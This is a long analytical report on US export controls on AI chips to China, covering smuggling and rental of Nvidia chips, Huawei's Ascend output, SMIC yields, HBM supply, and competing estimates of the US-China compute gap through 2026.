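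Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports, while maintaining that Nvidia had followed the rules. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first such acknowledgment. It adds nothing to the estimates of scale, because Jensen Huang gave no number, despite repeated questions about how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire considers this the hearing's main failure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

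### Renting chips abroad

The diversion estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was generally legal until November 2026, and renters could use Blackwell chips that Nvidia could not sell to China. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers rent chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

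ByteDance is the biggest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, according to SemiAnalysis. Erich Grunewald, citing the same firm, expected the two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents (about 625,000 H100-equivalents) in the summer of 2026. That cluster alone would have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Megaspeed also bought its chips to rent them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

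The sales ban had little effect on training at companies that could rent on this scale, apart from the cost of renting and the risk of losing access. That risk became real in November 2026. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The supply of new capacity therefore began to shrink well before the February deadline for existing data centers. One remaining gap is that Chinese companies can build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

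### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, excluding rented chips, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The table converts the forecast's percentages into amounts.

| Source | Forecast share | B300-equivalents | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | About 60% | 192,000, or some 480,000 H200s | About 10,000 each for several companies; some 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong |
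| Huawei's Ascend chips made in China | About 25% | 80,000 | No complete count yet |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through front companies | About 15% | 48,000 | Probably more |

Far fewer H200s reached the mainland than Grunewald forecast. If "several companies" means three to five, they received 30,000 to 50,000 H200s, or 6 to 10 percent of the H200 forecast. If the other parts of the forecast were right, the total would be 140,000 to 148,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of the forecast interval. If the chips in Hong Kong count as acquired, and there are 600,000 of them, the H200 forecast was too low. But those chips add nothing to China's working stock while they are in storage. Grunewald was right that the United States would allow large sales but did not foresee how firmly Beijing would limit them.

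The smuggling forecast of about 120,000 H100-equivalents looks too low, since it is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. If the whole $11 billion in the trade statistics paid for eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, China received about 220,000 Blackwells that way. That is a generous reading of weak data, but it would bring the total back to around 320,000. The overall forecast could therefore turn out about right, but only because smuggled chips made up for those Beijing kept out.

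### Poor enforcement or a rule that could not work

Critics often cite all of these sources of computing power as proof that export controls cannot work, while defenders often blame poor enforcement. One way to distinguish between these explanations is to consider what would have reached China if every company had obeyed the rules.

| Source | Rough size in H100-equivalents | Legal at the time? | What could have stopped it |
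|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 155,000 | Yes | A limit that ignored connection speed |
| H20, to April 2025 | 220,000 | Yes | A limit on memory speed |
| Diversion, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | No | Better enforcement |
| Rented chips | About 625,000 expected in one cluster | Generally, until November 2026 | A rule on remote access |

The 2022 rule allowed sales of the H800, which had H100-level processing power, so better enforcement could not have kept that level of processing power out of China. It also could not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad while that was legal.

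Enforcement failed to stop chips from being diverted to China. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling brought in more arithmetic power through 2025 than all the A800s, H800s and H20s together. Some of it looks preventable, because a regulator with enough staff could have looked into a buyer like Megaspeed. The company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

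The Megaspeed case may also involve a gap in the rules, which allow companies to sell AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. One of Megaspeed's suppliers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

It is less clear whether good enforcement could have stopped most smuggling. The two largest cases account for most of the known total, which suggests that watching a few big buyers would prevent much of it. But investigators and journalists are more likely to notice large schemes, so most undetected smuggling may be by small sellers, who are much harder to police.

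Prices are the best evidence that the controls had an effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At twice the price, a company gets half as many chips for its money. By late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server. Beijing's import limits account for some of the rise in H200 prices, but they don't explain the high price of Blackwells, which American law still bans from sale to China.

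## China's own chips and the slower effect of equipment controls

China also makes its own AI chips, and the United States tries to limit their number and quality by restricting the machines and parts used to make them. These controls act more slowly than a ban on finished chips, because the machines already in China keep making new chips, whereas a chip ban leaves China still using the chips it already has.

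Suppose a country's factories make one unit of computing power a year, and a complete ban on new machines begins after their first year. The factories still make one unit every year, because chipmaking machines can run for decades with spare parts and repairs (which US rules also restrict). If each chip lasts six years, the country's stock grows from 1 to 6 over the next five years before leveling off. In a country without factories, a complete ban on chips would stop the stock from growing immediately. The machine ban prevents factories from increasing their output, so its effect is the loss of the extra chips they would have made several years later.

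A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build and equip, so a machine blocked in late 2026 might not have made an AI chip until 2028 anyway. Epoch AI allows another five months to turn a wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips, into finished chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) assumes four months between a chip's sale and its first use. With Grunewald's 6 to 18 months for developing a model, the total from wafer to model is 15 to 27 months.

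Chinese companies have also had time to stock up on machines. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but Japan's matching rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), describes a pattern in which allied governments follow US controls six months later or never, and Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei spent almost nothing on such equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

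### From the 2019 block to SMIC's chips in 2026

Lithography machines use light to print a circuit's pattern on a wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had ordered one, but the Dutch government withheld the export license in 2019 under American pressure.

At first this had almost no effect on SMIC, which was only beginning to sell chips of the 14-nanometer class, and those don't need EUV. These class names no longer measure anything exactly, but a smaller number means a newer process with more densely packed transistors. For the next generation, SMIC got around the block by using older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposing each layer several times to print finer patterns. By 2022 it was making 7-nanometer-class chips this way, and in August 2023 one of them appeared in a Huawei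 phone. SMIC was still advancing four years after the 2019 decision, so the decision would have looked ineffective at that point.

The effect of equipment controls is much clearer in 2026. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. Taiwan's TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase its density by only about 20 percent, because every further exposure slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030 and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then.

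The block has limited the quality of SMIC's chips more than their quantity. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7-nanometer class or better would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Some of the machines behind this growth were still legal to buy. ASML could sell Chinese customers, including certain SMIC factories, one deep-ultraviolet model suited to 7-nanometer work.

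### Dies and yield

An AI chip does its calculations on a logic die, a rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer. For two years Huawei got many of its dies from TSMC, although US rules forbade it. Blablová and Rahman (2025) explain in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that TSMC officially made these dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo. They write that TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities after the dies turned out to match Huawei's. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, contains two, so that was enough for about 1.45 million chips. While this supply lasted, Huawei's output gave little indication of what SMIC could produce.

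SMIC's difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50 percent for its 7-nanometer process, against 90 percent at TSMC. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, yield drops exponentially with the area of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimeter × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. The formula also shows why Huawei shrank the dies of its new Ascend 950 from about 665 square millimeters to about 400. The yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent, and each wafer would give about 50 good dies instead of 14, with twice as much working silicon in total.

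Huawei can still sell some dies that fall short of the design. Shan and Patel (2026) found in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei sells the 950 in many versions and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory.

Even at these low yields, SMIC has enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips. The number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 8,600 wafers a month, a seventh of the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast. SMIC also needs capacity for phone chips, but it could produce far more Ascend dies if Huawei had enough memory to go with them.

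### Memory

HBM has been the main bottleneck since 2025, though a stockpile hid this for most of that time. According to Patel and colleagues, China accumulated 13 million stacks of HBM from all suppliers, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 memory rule and its compliance date. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the month's delay let China import enough memory for up to 875,000 chips, or about 700,000 if a fifth fail during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes. Even 700,000 is nearly as many Ascends as Huawei made in all of 2025, and that many 910Cs would have more computing power than all the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold to China before the April 2025 ban. The 7 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis alone, but Epoch AI also describes a rush in the last months of 2024.

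In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. They expected Chinese memory to be sufficient for only 250,000 to 300,000. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Probable source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
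| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The Samsung stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

The prediction about Chinese HBM still looks accurate, but Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei used it anyway in the 950PR, which reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C. Huawei designed the chip for a narrower task called prefill, the stage at which a model processes the user's input. Prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed, so slow memory matters less there than when the model writes its answer.

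Epoch AI infers that the 950PR's memory isn't HBM, partly because it appears in a photograph to sit too far from the dies. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, call its memory HBM. Downing (2026) writes in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei hasn't named its supplier and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. If the 950PR contains HBM, either Chinese production or smuggling is larger than Epoch AI thinks.

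China's best hope for its own supply of high-bandwidth memory is CXMT, its largest memory maker. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from late October that the company would begin making HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at the Korean company SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore get 29 to 43 percent as much usable memory as SK Hynix from the same number of wafers.

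This makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look optimistic for 2026, although CXMT could have supplied an older generation of HBM. If none of those chips were finished in time, Huawei's output would fall by only about 14 percent. The end of the stockpile matters more, because Huawei would need enough new HBM for some 650,000 more 950DTs to replace the computing power of the 910Cs in 2027.

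Smuggling could supply part of that. According to Patel and colleagues, two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, sent HBM to China attached to chips that did not work, so buyers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis believes this stopped after it published its findings. Epoch AI bases its figure for 2026 on unusual jumps in the two companies' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

### Packaging and software

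Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into one chip. It limits Huawei less than memory does, because China has decades of experience with packaging and US controls leave many of the necessary machines unrestricted. Packaging will become harder, though. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. SMIC's denser process would improve performance by a factor of about 1.2, so larger dies, more dies in each package and better designs would have to provide the remaining factor of 3.3. Bigger packages can fail in more places, and each failure wastes more memory.

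Software determines how much of a chip's speed its users get. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, according to Blablová and Rahman, and developers complain that CANN crashes often and has poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

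By late 2026 experts disagreed about how far CANN had come. Epoch AI wrote in September that CANN was still years behind CUDA. A month later Shan and Patel called Huawei's software mature and expected DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. Both views can be partly right, because DeepSeek has written much of its own software for these chips. A company with fewer expert programmers would have found CANN harder to use.

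DeepSeek has since shown that Ascends can serve its users. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. During two hours DeepSeek documented, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model wrote about 138 tokens per second per user. The system had already processed and stored most of the input, which makes it much easier to start answers quickly.

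The results per chip are less impressive. According to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), the 950DT generated text nearly as fast as an unnamed competing chip when it had few users. Under full load, its throughput was 33 percent of the competing chip's for processing input and 42 percent for generating text. DeepSeek would therefore need two to three 950DTs to replace one competing chip. If the competing chip is Nvidia's B300, the 42 percent is about as expected, because the 950DT reads its memory half as fast.

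Training on Chinese chips is less well documented. According to Blablová and Rahman, the first language model reportedly trained entirely on them was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If Meituan's chips were as fast as the 910C, its cluster would equal about 38,000 H100s, many times what DeepSeek needed for V3. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, runs several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips each. So Chinese companies can assemble enough chips for a large training run. Keeping tens of thousands of them working together for weeks is harder, and DeepSeek's attempt failed at this.

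### Output in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make nearly twice as many in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s, or about 350,000 B300s, in computing power. Grunewald had forecast only 320,000 B300-equivalents from all sources except renting. Most chips made after August won't be running before 2027, but the forecast still looks too low.

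The gap with American producers remains very large. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6 percent within the margins of error. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, describe a 25-fold gap, because Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power. Broadcom's deliveries for Google in one quarter were more than twice Huawei's output for the year. The gap in memory speed is smaller. Huawei's 950DT reads its memory slightly faster than an H100 but has half the arithmetic speed.

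*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. That is still far more than CXMT's memory would allow in a year, but the hundredfold claim does not account for how much Huawei has gained from slower memory and its foreign stockpile.

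Satellite images of Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, provide a check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated the electricity available for chips. They concluded that three AI buildings were running about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI sites in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

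According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's first AI building was running in June 2025, about 20 months after workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The third was running by August 2026, and a fourth should raise the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents around the end of December. Horinger will probably fall further behind, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects 1.8 million H100-equivalents for the American site in early 2027.

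For the same computing power, Horinger also needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 and, by Epoch AI's estimates, cost about two and a half times as much to build. China can get the electricity more easily than the chips. The 7 percent figure doesn't compare the two countries' total computing power, because Horinger holds only about 11 percent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March, and the rest are spread across other sites.

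Chinese companies want many more Ascends than Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's efficiency, the site would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Newer chips would probably fit more computing power into the same site, and Huawei could deliver the chips over several years.

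### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Huawei a protected market. Companies that would have bought Nvidia chips buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Their money pays for better chips and more factories, and their engineers fix faults in Huawei's software. Nvidia had 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 percent. Huang was lobbying to sell more chips in China, so he had a reason to stress the loss, but Nvidia's share has clearly dropped.

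The usual reply is that Beijing wanted China to make its own chips even without the controls. China's government published a national plan for the chip industry in June 2014 and set up a large investment fund for it that September, five years before the EUV block and eight before the first AI chip controls. A 2017 government plan for AI again named hardware as a weakness. Patel and colleagues conclude that China will keep expanding production until it is self-sufficient, whatever the United States sells. Beijing's import limits support this, since it restricted the H20 and the H200 after Washington had allowed their sale.

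But government plans don't determine what companies buy, and ten years after the 2014 plan, Nvidia still dominated. In Blablová and Rahman's data on 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90 percent were trained on Western chips. The controls gave companies a reason to put up with Huawei's software, which government policy had not done. Shan and Patel describe DeepSeek as unable to buy the computing power it needs and helping Huawei in exchange for hardware. China's drive for its own chips began before the controls, as the 2014 plan shows, but the controls may well have sped it up.

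Nvidia's market share can fall without any rise in Chinese production. Suppose Chinese companies buy 90 chips from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei, and a ban then cuts Nvidia's sales to 10. Nvidia's share falls from 90 to 50 percent, as Jensen Huang reported. But Huawei sells no more chips than before, and China gets a fifth as many in total.

Huawei's actual output has grown roughly threefold from 2024 to 2026, if we compare Patel and colleagues' estimate of 507,000 Ascends for 2024 with Epoch AI's figure for 2026. Blablová and Rahman cite a much lower figure for 2024, 200,000, which would make the growth faster. Some of that growth may be due to the demand that the chip ban created, but Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited how many chips it could make, regardless of demand.

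Patel and colleagues estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.2 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. The 2026 figure is an upper limit, since at the yields calculated above it would take almost all of SMIC's advanced capacity, but even a third of it would exceed what Huawei will make that year. So a ban on Nvidia chips increases demand for Ascends, while the controls on memory and machines limit the supply. Through 2026, the supply controls have mattered more. The backfire argument would be much stronger if the United States banned sales of its own chips to China but let China buy HBM and EUV machines freely.

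If the US sold Nvidia chips to China to weaken Huawei, Huawei would lose some orders, but Chinese AI companies would have far more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. That amount is more than three times what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026.

If the controls do strengthen Huawei as a competitor, most of the harm to the United States would come later. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. It has only begun to rent out Ascend 950s abroad through its cloud service, according to a December headline from TechNode. So although Nvidia has lost sales in China, it has hardly had to compete with Huawei elsewhere.

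Huawei could sell more chips abroad around the end of the decade, once CXMT makes enough memory for Huawei to have chips to spare. Foreign buyers would then find better software than Huawei could have offered in 2022, partly because companies such as DeepSeek have written it. DeepSeek has released its code for Huawei's Ascend chips under a license that lets anyone use it, and the code will remain available even if the United States lifts every control. Huawei's small presence abroad in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the backfire argument.

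## How much computing power China has

Export controls affect chips before they affect models and services, so any effect should appear first in the amount of compute China has. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for that amount. Chinese companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, smuggled chips leave few records, and none of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers. Researchers have estimated the total by adding up chip supplies, by inferring it from the AI work that Chinese companies do, and by listing known data centers.

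### Adding up chip supplies

Aqib Zakaria's count of China's chip supply, published by ChinaTalk in April 2026, includes every kind of chip that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
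| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue. Its least certain part is the 198,000 A100s that China probably bought before the first ban, since Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and Zakaria had to guess China's share. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese-made H100-equivalents, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with about 70,000.

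Rented chips are China's largest source of computing power and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. Nine million would be almost half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so the upper bound mainly reflects how little people outside the cloud companies know.

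ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the range is closer to 2.2 to 4 million. Ignoring worn-out chips matters much less, since the total would fall by only about 2 percent even if every A100 from before the first ban were already out of service.

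Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because the data centers are far away. A reader replied that distance hardly matters and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about distance. The chips in a training run exchange data inside the data center, and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect the results.

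In a speech posted on the website of China's National Data Administration, an official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, and half as many if 8-bit. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, excluding rented ones, is 1.8 million. The 16-bit figure is fairly close to that count, though a government total may not include every smuggled chip.

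In a newer count, the think tank IFP put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). 정's *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026) gives the 4.6 million figure for the end of 2026 instead, with 24 percent of that compute rented abroad and 22 percent smuggled.

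The other 54 percent, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, should be legal imports and Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's figures for those two sources, plus the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, come to about 2.2 million. Licensed H200s and the 2026 output of Huawei's Chinese competitors would fill some of the gap. So IFP's total is plausible, at least for the chips easiest to count.

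### Working back from demand

In ChinaTalk's other count, Nick Corvino estimates that China's AI services use the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Operators need more chips than that because demand drops at night and they keep spare capacity for busy hours. Corvino assumes that chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the total to about 431,000 H100-equivalents.

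Corvino estimates China's training needs by adding up the likely runs of five large companies, ten medium-sized labs and five state or military-linked groups, along with research and the training of video, image and driving models. The total is 298 million chip-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months a year at 80 percent utilization provides about 2,336 hours, so China would need 128,000 such chips. The chips needed for inference bring the total to about 558,000.

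Corvino then divides by 20 percent, the assumed share of China's chips working at a given moment, and gets 2.8 million. A share of 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

This last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for users and chips between training runs. About 271,000 chips are at work at an average moment, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing that total by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million, and the range becomes 0.9 to 2.7 million.

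ChinaTalk finds it encouraging that its two authors independently estimated demand at 2.8 million before comparing results. Their agreement is less reassuring if the correct figure is half that. Both could also have missed something, particularly military uses, which leave few public traces.

Demand counts are also limited for judging export controls because they don't measure how much computing companies would have done with more chips. They cover only the work companies manage to run, which falls when chips are short. Corvino calculated that China would need about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if inference doubled during the year, and 11 million if it grew fivefold, in line with the growth in AI use worldwide. IFP's figure of 4.6 million is close to the first of these. Chinese companies either became much more efficient, put idle chips to work, or served far less demand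 than fivefold growth would imply.

### Listing data centers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses company announcements, rankings and other public records to list 501 AI supercomputers that began operating from 2019 to early 2025. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the listed computing power and China had 15 percent.

The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's computing power for AI. Pilz and colleagues think it still broadly reflects how that power is divided between countries, but small differences in coverage would greatly change the ratio of American to Chinese capacity. If the list included 20 percent of American capacity and 10 percent of Chinese capacity, the true ratio would be 2.5 to 1. If those percentages were reversed, it would be 10 to 1. Chinese owners may have become more secretive, although Pilz and colleagues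 found no sign that this had reduced the list's coverage.

The list also leaves out any system with less than 1 percent of the computing power of the leading one at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed the equivalent of roughly 2,000 H100s to qualify. Many of the scattered clusters that Chinese firms built in 2023 were probably too small. The list is better suited to comparing large training sites, and includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

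Satellite images can reveal unannounced sites and show whether they are operating. But the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Cottier and Bye found at Huawei's Horinger site are less than 2 percent of IFP's total for China. Covering the country would take dozens of such studies, which would still miss chips in small or ordinary-looking buildings.

### How the choice of chips changes the ratio

The ratio of US to Chinese computing power depends heavily on what researchers include. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 percent. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

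For China, this count includes only Huawei chips and legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips. The next table adds the missing sources one at a time and compares each total with the 14 million H100-equivalents that the five American companies owned. The figure for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, the median estimate from Epoch AI's separate study of chip diversion. The figures for rented chips and smaller Chinese chipmakers come from ChinaTalk.

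| Chips included for China | China's total, in H100-equivalents | American companies' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.05 million | 13 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips added | 1.7 million | 8 to 1 |
| Other Chinese-made chips added | 1.9 million | 7 to 1 |
| Rented chips added | 2.9 million | 5 to 1 |

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power at the same moment can therefore be 13 to 1 or 5 to 1. The comparison also leaves out American owners outside the big five, such as xAI and CoreWeave, so the ratios for the United States as a whole would be somewhat higher.

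### Pilz and Khan's estimates for the end of 2026

The most careful comparison for the end of 2026 is *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan published through IFP in December. They project that the top five American AI developers will have on average ten times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, with an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18 times.

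| What Pilz and Khan compare | American lead |
|---|---|
| Top five developers, by processing speed | 10 to 1 |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| All chips, by the country they are in | 11 to 1 |
| All chips, by the country of their user | 8.1 to 1 |

Rented chips account for most of the difference between 11 to 1 and 8.1 to 1. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents is included in China's total when chips are counted by user, but not when they are counted by location. If Chinese companies rent 24 percent of their compute abroad, as IFP estimated in October, only 76 percent of it is in China. Adding the rented chips to China's total would lower the 11 to 1 ratio to about 8.4 to 1, close to Pilz and Khan's 8.1 to 1.

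The American lead is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic because China has many chips, such as the H20, with slow arithmetic and fast memory. Nvidia's B300, by contrast, has about two and a half times the H100's speed in both. The 6.2 to 1 lead in memory bandwidth is a better guide to how many users the leading developers can serve, while the 10 to 1 lead in arithmetic is a better guide to how much training they can do. Pilz and Khan's memory figure covers only the top five developers. If memory narrowed the gap between all American and Chinese users of AI chips by the same proportion, that gap would be about 5 to 1.

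The ratio by location is the right one for measuring how a sales ban affects China's own stock of chips. The ratio by user is better for estimating what Chinese developers can build in a given year, since it makes no difference whether they own their chips or rent them. The 11-to-1 figure makes the controls look more effective than they were while renting was legal.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has 9 times as much compute as China overall, but that one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The lab ratio falls below the interval around Pilz and Khan's average of 10, although the two estimates may not compare the same companies. Both of Parrack's ratios can be correct if the United States divides its compute among more developers than China does.

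Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of the compute advantage, because running more experiments at once doesn't speed up research proportionally. By the same rule, Pilz and Khan's figure of a tenfold lead would imply research only about three times faster.

IFP's October report put the American lead in training compute at about 16 to 1, according to ServerNews. The ratio may be this high because training needs the best chips, which are the hardest for China to get. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that the United States has "roughly seven times as much compute capacity" but doesn't say what the figure includes.

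### Why the ratio cannot be traced back to 2022

To measure the controls' effect, we would need the ratio of US to Chinese computing power just before the first ban and in each year since. An 8-to-1 US lead in 2026 is stronger evidence of an effect if the lead was 3 to 1 in 2022 than if it was 7 to 1. The published estimates don't allow this comparison.

| Source | Date | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
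| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 5 to 1 | Listed supercomputers, by location |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 13 to 1 | Five American companies against Chinese owners, without smuggled or rented chips |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 to 1 | National totals |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | About 7 to 1 | Not stated |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | 8.1 to 1 | All chips, by user |

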